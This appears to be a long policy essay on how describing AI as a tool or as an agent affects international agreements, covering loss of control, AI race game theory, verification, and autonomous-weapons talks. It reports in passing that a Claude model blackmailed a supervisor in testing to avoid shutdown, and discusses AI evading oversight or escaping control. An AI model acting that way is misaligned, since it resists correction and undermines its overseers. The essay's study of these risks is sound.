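# How describing AI as a tool or as an agent shapes what diplomats can agree on

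## Tool and agent: two ways an official text can describe AI

Governments have negotiated over artificial intelligence since the 2010s, when diplomats in Geneva began discussing weapons that choose their own targets. They have since done so at the United Nations in New York, at a series of AI summits that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and in direct talks between the United States and China. The texts from these meetings describe AI in two ways. Tool framing describes AI as an instrument, so that harm comes from the people or states that use it. Agent framing describes AI as something that acts, so that harm can come from the system against the wishes of its makers or users. Many texts use both framings; at Bletchley, governments put misuse and problems of control into a single sentence.

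Negotiators can spend days on one word because the agreed words determine what a government has promised and what it can later accuse others of breaking. A government that promises not to use AI for some purpose can still build whatever it likes, while one that promises to keep AI under human control has accepted a limit on how it runs its own systems, and perhaps on what its companies may sell. A government might well accept one promise and refuse the other, so the choice of description could determine what governments can agree on. But the description may also matter very little, if governments decide based on what they want, which forum they are in and whether anyone could detect violations, and choose the words afterwards.

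### Misuse, loss of control and delegation

The tool framing is associated with misuse, which is deliberate harmful use of AI by a person, group or state, and the agent framing with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that grew out of the Bletchley summit, puts misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability.

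Misusing AI as a tool can lead to a loss of control, so the two categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could build or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the case of people who deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

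Neither description fits delegation well, which means handing a decision that a person used to make to a machine. The machine may do exactly what its owner asked, and nobody need intend any harm. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how delegation can lead to what researchers call passive loss of control. Competitors pressure each other to hand over important decisions quickly, people come to trust the results, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can oversee them in practice. In active loss of control, a system works around human oversight or resists it.

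None of these terms is as precise as a treaty lawyer would want. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls loss of control "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its guardrails would technically qualify. A promise to prevent loss of control could therefore refer to chatbot failures like this one or to a catastrophe.

That looseness also explains why the phrase "human control" appears under both framings. A human control clause is a promise that people will keep a stated decision or system under their control. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can read it as a rule about responsibility: a person must make the choice and answer for it, as with any other weapon or machine. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent can read the same words as a restraint on a system that might otherwise act independently. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026),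 in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A general might have complete control of a targeting system while the elected government has lost control of the general. A negotiator can write "human control" without specifying which human has control, or of what.

The phrase is popular. El Khyat (2026), in *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*, reported in September that 20 countries and the European Union had backed a call that included it. Two months later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi by saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced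 AI. In Bessent's sentence, the machine makes the decisions and the humans are "involved" in some unspecified way. Diplomats use the term constructive ambiguity for wording left vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it.

### What framing means, and how much it can do

The word "framing" comes from the study of political communication, and its usual definition is from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that favours a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and how to fix it. Entman's example is American news during the Cold War, when reporters treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral verdict and US support for the other side as the cure.

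An attack on a hospital's computers, carried out mostly by an AI system, can be described in either framing. In the tool framing, the problem is a crime, the attacker caused it and deserves the blame, and the remedy is police cooperation. In the agent framing, the problem is an AI system that could break into hospital computers and that nobody stopped. The cause is its training or its permissions, some of the blame moves to the developer, and the remedy might be testing before release. Both accounts can be accurate. Entman holds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and the tool framing leaves out the developer.

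The best-known evidence that frames change choices is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman describes. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. When the certain outcome was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When it was worded as "400 people will die", 22 percent did.

 

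That result may not apply directly to diplomacy. The subjects answered a hypothetical question in an experiment, whereas diplomats have instructions, lawyers and weeks to read a draft. Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the reader. He also calls the frame of a news story "the imprint of power", meaning that it records which interests competed to dominate the story. If diplomatic texts work the same way, their framing may show which side won the argument without having helped that side win.

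*AI is Like…* (Maas 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, follows metaphors through five stages: what people invent, how scholars study it, what reaches the regulatory agenda, which options policymakers consider, and how legislators and judges apply the law. It lists 55 analogies for AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a "tool" directs their attention to reliability and engineering, while "malicious actor tool" directs it to criminals and terrorists. With "agent", the focus is on goals, incentives and the gradual shift of power away from humans, and with "autonomous system" it is on human control and gaps in responsibility. The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals in combat, and each comparison leads to a different view of whether autonomous weapons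 are lawful.

Maas's evidence also shows the limits of how much a description can influence people. In a 2011 study, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", but most of the "virus" group still recommended policing. Campaigners who emphasised gruesome injuries helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned, but had less success with "killer robots". Maas also describes how Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines, so the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But their preference for "tool" resulted from an earlier anti-American political campaign.

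### Whether AI is a tool

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) objects to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". In Margaryan's view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and can monitor and reflect on its own conduct. Margaryan argues that machines currently do none of this, and that calling them agents hides the people who design and control them.

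Engineers define "agent" less strictly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, a definition that includes a thermostat. Someone can accept everything Margaryan says about intention and still think "tool" has become a poor description, because the case for calling the systems agents is based on what they do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes these systems from older automation by how they plan. Older automation followed a fixed path, while a model now generates its plan as it goes, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

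In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operation. In May the research group METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its measurements above 16 hours had become unreliable. The hours are the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. They do not show how long the AI runs unattended, and it usually finishes several times faster than the expert. Still, a system that completes a day or more of skilled work makes many choices that its user never sees.

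Such systems sometimes make choices that no user wanted. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* recounts Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed a supervisor during testing to avoid being shut down. The claim that the harm depends on the user does not cover that case. The evidence for the larger fear, that people could permanently lose control, is weaker. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of the relevant behaviours and found that the evidence supported only a verdict of "weakly plausible", mostly because laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, and they excluded passive loss of control.

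Autonomy also comes in degrees. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scale from tools that only propose actions for a person to approve to systems that run continuously unless a person overrides them. The same model can be at either end, depending on the permissions its operator gives it, so no single label fits all AI. Drafters can sometimes avoid choosing a label. The EU's AI Act, for example, deliberately does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains.

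"Tool" can be an aim as well as a description. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they mean this as a description, a prediction and a prescription. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for building "Tool AI" instead of systems that people could not control. A minister who calls AI a tool at a summit may be describing what it is or saying what it should remain.

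### Treaties, resolutions, declarations and readouts

A commitment is anything the parties to a text say they will do or not do, whether or not it is legally binding. Treaties bind the states that ratify them. A state that breaks one must stop and repair the damage, but Just Security notes that no central authority enforces this and that rivalries often paralyse the UN Security Council. A UN General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to governments, except on the UN's own budget and internal business. It is useful as evidence because the vote is often recorded country by country, and because governments can give an explanation of vote, a public statement of why they voted as they did.

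A political declaration is a public promise with no legal force. Governments can sign one quickly, without parliamentary ratification, and drop it almost as quickly. A readout is weaker evidence of agreement because it is one government's published summary of a meeting, which the other side may not have agreed to. Bessent's remark in a television interview is weaker evidence than a readout.

These differences make the framings hard to compare. Governments accept stronger language when it commits them to less, so a strong sentence about loss of control in a declaration does not prove that agent framing made agreement easier.

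### Five questions to put to a text

The same five questions can be put to a treaty or a readout:

1. What is the source of harm?
2. What does the text restrict: use, delegation, development or information?
3. Who owes the duty?
4. Who refused?
5. How could anyone see a breach?

Two invented sentences about electricity show the difference. The first describes AI as a tool: "States shall not use artificial intelligence to disrupt another state's electricity supply." The second describes it as an agent: "States shall ensure that a person can at any time stop an artificial intelligence system that operates an electricity grid."

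The tool sentence addresses harm from a hostile state and restricts how AI is used. The agent sentence addresses harm from the AI system itself, which may be running the grid of the state that made the promise, so harm can occur without an enemy. It restricts delegation by allowing a government to hand the grid to a machine only if a person can take it back. Neither sentence regulates development, as a rule about testing models before release would, or information sharing, as a duty to report accidents would.

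States owe a duty in both cases, but the duties differ. A government can keep the promise that treats AI as a tool by restraining its own forces. To keep the promise that treats AI as an agent, it has to use domestic law to make power companies and software suppliers act. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh that such law could tie each AI agent to a legally responsible person, or give the agent legal personality and assets of its own to pay damages. International law has no comparable status for AI agents. According to Just Security, an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and states usually answer for foreseeable harms. The duty in the agent sentence therefore has to be one of precaution.

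A government could reject either invented sentence for reasons unrelated to its views on AI. One whose war plans include attacking the enemy's power stations would reject the tool sentence, and one that wanted no foreign say over its infrastructure would reject the agent sentence. So with real texts, a list of who refused is not enough to show what governments think of AI. The reasons they gave, in explanations of vote or elsewhere, are better evidence.

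A breach of the tool sentence would cause a blackout that everyone could see, though investigators would struggle to prove who caused it and whether AI was involved. A breach of the agent sentence might produce no visible sign for years. To detect it, another government would have to send inspectors into the grid's control room and ask the operator to demonstrate the override, and few governments let foreigners into those rooms.

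## What each description should make easier or harder to agree

Describing AI as an agent could make it easier for rival governments to agree, because a system that escaped control would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. It could also make agreement harder, because the obvious way to avoid an uncontrollable system is to stop short of building it, and no government wants to be the one that stops. If AI is described as a tool, governments can fairly easily agree to condemn its misuse by terrorists, but misuse by states is harder to agree on because the text would apply to the governments negotiating it.

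### Loss of control as a common enemy

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, the legal scholar Bayer (2025) compares an AI that has escaped control to an alien invasion, a threat that might lead governments to set aside their feuds. Bayer expects governments to disagree about AI's effects on jobs and freedoms because their answers depend on political values, and therefore argues that a first treaty should leave out human rights and cover only the prevention of a global catastrophe. Bayer also expects governments to find it easy to compromise on this because the danger seems distant.

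In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off and the loser worse off, but loss of control over AI would harm both the developer and its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls it a "public cost". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts it as the third danger of a race between the United States and China, after the familiar ones of losing the race and starting a war. A state with a decisive lead in AI might dominate all the others, but a superintelligent system outside human control might dominate that state too.

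None of this will lead a government to agree if it does not believe the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Bayer's compromise is easy to accept because the danger is remote, but that also gives a government little reason to keep its promise once doing so becomes difficult.

### Limits that cost an advantage

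An agreement about uncontrollable systems has to restrict something. A government gives up little by accepting a human control clause on one decision, such as launching a nuclear weapon, if it never meant to give that decision to a machine. It gives up a great deal by accepting a limit on training the most capable models, because governments are competing over those models. In 2024 a US commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that thinks this way will see a proposal about loss of control as a request to give up the technology it is competing for.

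A government will also ask how it would know whether the other side had stopped. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Even Bayer, who is hopeful about a treaty, thinks strict limits on chips or training would drive the work underground, as Prohibition did with alcohol. Bayer would instead regulate the software interfaces through which advanced models connect to other programs, and cut off developers who broke the rules. This would limit deployment rather than development, and Bayer concedes that a superintelligent system might get round it by acting through people.

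So describing AI as an agent should make agreement easier when the text restricts delegation and harder when it restricts development. A text that mentions loss of control without specifying which of the two it restricts can win support from both kinds of government, though they may expect different things from it.

### Misuse by outsiders and misuse by the rival

Rivals can treat terrorists and criminal gangs as a common enemy without discussing machines that have goals of their own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists reasons why rivals have worked together on sensitive technology, and one is that neither can manage a risk alone. The United States and China, for example, agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic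 designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) covers misuse and the spread of dangerous AI alongside misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Adding all three risks to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation in this kind of model seems to depend on the harm falling on both sides, and a terrorist with a biological weapon can cause such harm just as a runaway AI can.

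A government that proposes a ban on AI attacks against power grids is telling the rival state that it expects such attacks. Describing AI as a tool should therefore make agreement easier when the misusers are outside the negotiations, and harder when they are the governments negotiating. Critics say that describing AI as an agent hides human responsibility, and they are right to the extent that this description lets two governments discuss a danger without either accusing the other.

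### A race between two states, in numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show how far a shared danger changes the incentives. Suppose two states must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. These numbers are invented and represent only how much each government likes the outcome.

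These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing yields 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 1. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a probability *p* of ending in a disaster that reduces each side's payoff by 10. Each side's expected payoff then falls by 10*p* in every case except mutual restraint.

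| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Both restrain | One races: the racer | One races: the state that restrains | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 each | 4 | 1 | 2 each |
| 0.1 | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| 0.2 | 3 each | 2 | -1 | 0 each |

At *p* = 0.1, a state that breaks mutual restraint gets 3, the same as it had under restraint. Above that it does worse, so mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual racing is stable too. At *p* = 0.2, a state that stops while its rival continues falls from 0 to -1, because it gives up the competition and still faces the disaster. Stopping alone leaves it worse off however large *p* becomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

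The choice then depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when *p* times *q* is at least 0.1. If the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the state must be at least 50 percent sure that its rival will show restraint. If it is 50 percent, the state need only be 20 percent sure. Below 10 percent, restraint is not the better choice even if the state trusts its rival completely. Persuading leaders that loss of control is likely can therefore make agreement easier by lowering the trust they need, but it cannot replace trust.

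Both governments also have to be persuaded. If one of them puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, it expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing against a restrained rival and will race. The other then does better by racing too, even if it is terrified. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result at the research organisation RAND. When the perceived costs exceed the gains from being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but states may still accelerate. They argue that coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. A joint statement might help create that knowledge if each side thinks the other means it.

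One of Bayer's conclusions is that if nations cannot trust each other enough to deal with so distant a threat, some of them must be planning to use autonomous AI against their adversaries. The game weakens this conclusion, because in it two governments with no such plan can fear the disaster equally and still race.

### How much danger is enough

The 10 percent threshold comes from the numbers chosen above. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general model in which the threshold depends on how bad the disaster is compared with how good it is to win. If the two are equally large, restraint can hold only if the chance of disaster is above 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. A reader objected that a leader might see superintelligence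 as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make the prize much larger. The post argues that once the game is a stag hunt, the hard part is verification and assurance.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for states to pause. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race and neither has much doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By their formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other kept racing. Between those values, as in the stag hunt, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same.

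If the states are less certain about what superintelligence requires, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This makes agreement easier to reach, because neither side is confident that a sprint would win.

States in this model can rationally pause alone because only the winner's precautions determine whether catastrophe follows, so a careful state that still wins makes everyone safer. The simpler game assumes that one state's caution changes nothing. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on whether a second developer adds much to the danger, and people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about that.

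*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs behind a race are also reasons to avoid it, because superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when people would be most likely to lose control of it. It concludes that mutual restraint is "both preferable and achievable". The games above support "preferable" when the danger is high enough, but they are not enough to support "achievable".

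All of these models treat each country as a single player. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-play games in which companies also raced each other, especially when governments gave them broad autonomy and ignored the risks. An understanding between two heads of government would not restrain such companies without domestic law.

### Bargaining and enforcement

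*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides cooperation between states into two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then have to enforce the one they chose, usually by threatening to retaliate against cheating. A deal is easier to enforce when states gain less from cheating, suffer more without a deal, care more about the future, and detect violations sooner.

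The payoffs with no chance of disaster show how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose they arrive every year, and each government values next year's payoff 10 percent less than this year's. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 a year. One that races in secret gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and starts racing too, and 2 a year after that. By Fearon's condition, the agreement holds if detection takes less than about six and a half years. If a leader values next year's payoff 30 percent less, perhaps because of an election, the limit is just under two years.

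Those limits look generous, but they depend on the game continuing after cheating is detected. A state that already has a decisive advantage has little to fear from retaliation. Under an agreement to limit the development of superintelligence, states would have to detect cheating before it produced such an advantage, which might leave very little time if AI began to improve itself quickly. Ordinary enforcement therefore works worst in the situation that the strongest version of the agent framing describes.

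Fearon expects governments to anticipate this. When they think monitoring is infeasible, he expects them to discuss how to make it feasible, commit to vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. A weak clause about loss of control therefore does not show that the idea itself put governments off, since they may take the danger seriously but see no way to check compliance with a stronger promise. Serious bargaining also tends to happen where enforcement already looks manageable, so a study of only finished agreements will understate how much of an obstacle enforcement is.

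Bargaining itself can also fail. Fearon shows that the longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms. Trade negotiators in the Kennedy Round made their key concessions only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire in 1967. Negotiators on AI might, for example, hold out over where to set a limit. A cap at today's level would preserve the leader's advantage, and a higher one would let the follower catch up.

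The parties would also have to define what they were limiting. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent essay in which Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" something nobody can currently conceive of. They rightly reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, but a treaty would still have to define it.

### Hostility and information

The tool framing may affect the AI race by changing how hostile the competitors are to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by cutting safety precautions. One variable is enmity, or how much a team minds if a rival succeeds. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

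In a simple model of a race between two teams, skill can count for as much as cutting corners, and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. At maximum enmity, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity is half as strong, both teams take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. With five teams at maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The model is far too simple to yield a forecast, but it suggests a drawback of describing AI mainly as a weapon in the rival's hands. Negotiators who convince their own governments that the rival's success would be a catastrophe also give them a reason to race harder.

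In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know each other's abilities, because a team with a close rival cuts more corners. This is consistent with Fearon, who treats information as the means of enforcement, because the teams have no agreement to enforce and can use what they learn only to compete. With an agreement in place, the useful kind of inspection would confirm that a state had complied without showing how good its models were.

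### What rivals can research together

Bucknall and colleagues look at technical work on AI safety, where governments could start to build assurance before they have a treaty. They name four risks of working with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Given these risks, they judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or tests of what AI models can do.

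Verification is easier to agree on because it can be limited to checking a state's existing claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. One precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a state that helped design the checking system might build in a way to cheat. Protocols, such as common rules for reporting AI accidents, consist mostly of what everyone already knows, though governments and companies sometimes shape standards to their own advantage.

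Misuse by outsiders is the easiest danger for governments to condemn together, but it is awkward for them to study together. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack on domestic infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give a rival. Methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues think that work on evaluating systems for monitoring and controlling AI does not seem to carry the same risks as testing the models themselves, though they did not compare the benefits of the two topics. The agent framing might therefore make cooperation on research easier, even though it probably makes limits on development harder to agree.

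### Polls and experiments

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, so a mutual pause is becoming more plausible. They base this partly on opinion polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 61 percent of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity. In 2025 polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

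These figures show concern, but they do not establish a trend because the three polls asked different questions. They also do not show how the description of AI affected the answers. An experimenter would have to measure that by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same event. Half might read that criminals used an AI system to shut down a hospital, and half that the system did it against its operator's instructions. Both groups would say whether they supported the same treaty, and the difference in support would be the effect of the description.

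The result would be harder to interpret than Kahneman and Tversky's, because their two wordings described identical outcomes. An attack by criminals and an attack by a runaway system are different events, so people may have good reason to respond to them differently.

Even a large effect on the public would be weak evidence of an effect on negotiators, though public opinion might influence them through elections. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors, even though a governing party also has the shorter-term aim of staying in power. Participants in the role-play games acted as decision-makers, which is closer to diplomacy, but the games were about races and did not compare two descriptions of the same risk.

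### If the wording only records interests

A sceptic can accept everything above about danger, trust and inspection and still hold that governments decide their positions before they choose the words. On this view, a state that is ahead in AI will refuse limits on development whether the text calls the danger misuse or loss of control, and a state that is behind may welcome limits under either description.

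Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, offers the sceptic some support. Texts from the UN, the OECD and the military AI summits share much of their language: they announce a new era, treat the spread of AI as inevitable and pair each opportunity with a risk. If texts with very different commitments use the same phrases, the phrases cannot explain the differences. Natorski also finds that governments keep the decisive say over agendas and commitments, even in forums that include companies and campaigners. But Natorski thinks the language still shapes how governments deal with AI, by making some kinds of action seem legitimate.

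The best evidence against the sceptic would be a government that changed its position on an obligation when only the description changed. For example, it might refuse to give notice of large training runs when the stated reason is loss of control, then accept the same duty when the stated reason is theft by terrorists. Researchers can check for this by comparing successive drafts, when they become public. The sceptic's case would be stronger if a government accepted a phrase in a political declaration but refused the identical phrase in a treaty, because the obstacle must then have been the legal force of the promise.

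Timing also helps show whether a government's interests shaped its wording. If it adopts the language of loss of control only after it falls behind in the race, its interests probably came first. If the language changes first, and the government later pays for inspections or gives up a system it wanted, that is harder for the sceptic to explain. A serious accident would make the order hard to judge, since it could change a government's wording and its estimate of the danger at once.

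The description might also matter before bargaining begins. If officials describe AI as a weapon, the subject may go to disarmament diplomats, and if they describe it as a hazard that might escape control, it may go to science ministries. The two groups have different instructions and different ideas of a good outcome. Comparing votes on a finished text would miss this effect, because the choice of forum determines who votes.

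## Autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons were the first issue that made diplomats decide how to describe machines that act on their own. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics", arguing that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began the same year. Its main objection was that a person should make the decision to kill, even if a weapon would hit exactly its intended targets.

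That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The CCW restricts or bans weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and one of its five protocols outlawed blinding lasers in 1995. After informal meetings, the members decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group and the convention both decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

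### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, ten of which it had drafted the year before. The first is that international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). People must also keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Other principles call for a responsible chain of human command, legal reviews of new weapons and precautions against terrorists acquiring them.

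Governments that want a new treaty and governments that oppose one can both accept the principle on accountability. Opponents take it as confirmation that the law already binds every commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and so has no gap to fill. Supporters can argue that if only people can be accountable, nobody should field a weapon whose actions no person could fairly answer for. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' statement to the expert group, welcomed the same line in a later draft.

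The group also agreed that policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. This makes the tool framing a rule. The case for the rule is similar to Margaryan's argument that calling machines agents hides the people who control them. A soldier who could say that the weapon "decided" to fire would have an excuse that the law does not allow.

A weapon can behave in ways nobody intended without having a mind, so drafters still have to address that risk even if they avoid describing weapons in human terms. The principles address it only generally, by calling for risk assessments and appropriate interaction between people and machines, and governments could accept them without giving up any weapons.

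### China's definition of 2018

While the group was drafting these principles, China proposed a definition that describes something much more like an agent. Its working paper of April 2018 lists five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of the task.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
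- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

At the same meeting China said it would support a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The protocol would not have covered their development, and its definition was so narrow that the ban would have applied to very few weapons.

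Suppose a drone patrols an area for six hours and attacks any radar it recognises without human approval. It is lethal, but it falls outside China's definition because its operator can recall it at any time. A drone also falls outside the definition if its software stays the same during flight or if it attacks only radars. A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, so each one narrows the ban.

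An army seems unlikely to want a weapon with all five features. A commander has no use for a machine that cannot be stopped and might attack the commander's own troops, and weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are already illegal. A government could therefore support China's proposed ban and still develop every autonomous weapon it had a military reason to want.

Blinding lasers, which states successfully banned before armies had used them widely, are a weak precedent for banning the weapon defined in China's paper. The lasers were a real military option, whereas the weapon in the paper is useless to its owner, even if it is the weapon people fear most. China made the effect of its definition clearer in 2022, when it distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons, with features much like these five, from acceptable ones. Nearly everything an army might buy would be acceptable.

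Like China, Britain set a high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time. Britain said it had no such weapons and no plans to develop them. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of other governments.

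The December 2025 draft of the expert group's text, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses most of the same features differently. China's paper uses them to determine which weapons count as LAWS, whereas the draft counts a much wider class of weapons and lists several of the features as things that states must avoid or prevent.

| Feature | China's 2018 definition | The December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
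| Lethality | The weapon must be able to kill | A weapon used only to injure people or damage objects can still count |
| Autonomy | No human control during the whole task | A weapon can still count if a person sets the parameters of its targets |
| Termination | Nobody can stop it | States should ensure that they can deactivate it in time |
| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks regardless of target | States may not use inherently indiscriminate LAWS |
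| Evolution | It expands its abilities beyond human expectations | States should ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |

The radar-hunting drone counts as a LAWS under the draft, and its owner would have to be able to call it back. Both texts reflect the fear that a machine might escape control, but only the draft would require armies to change anything about the weapons they are likely to have.

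### Human judgment, human control and the two tiers

A US Defense Department directive of 2012, updated in 2023, defines autonomous weapons broadly as any that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. Designers of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then leave the weapon alone, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment a given weapon needs. The wording suits a military that wants to use autonomous weapons and keep its officers responsible for them.

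Campaigners and many governments wanted "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues interpret as requiring constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Other governments, including France and Germany, thought the necessary human involvement depended on the circumstances. A missile-defence system on a ship in the open sea, for example, might need less supervision than a drone over a city.

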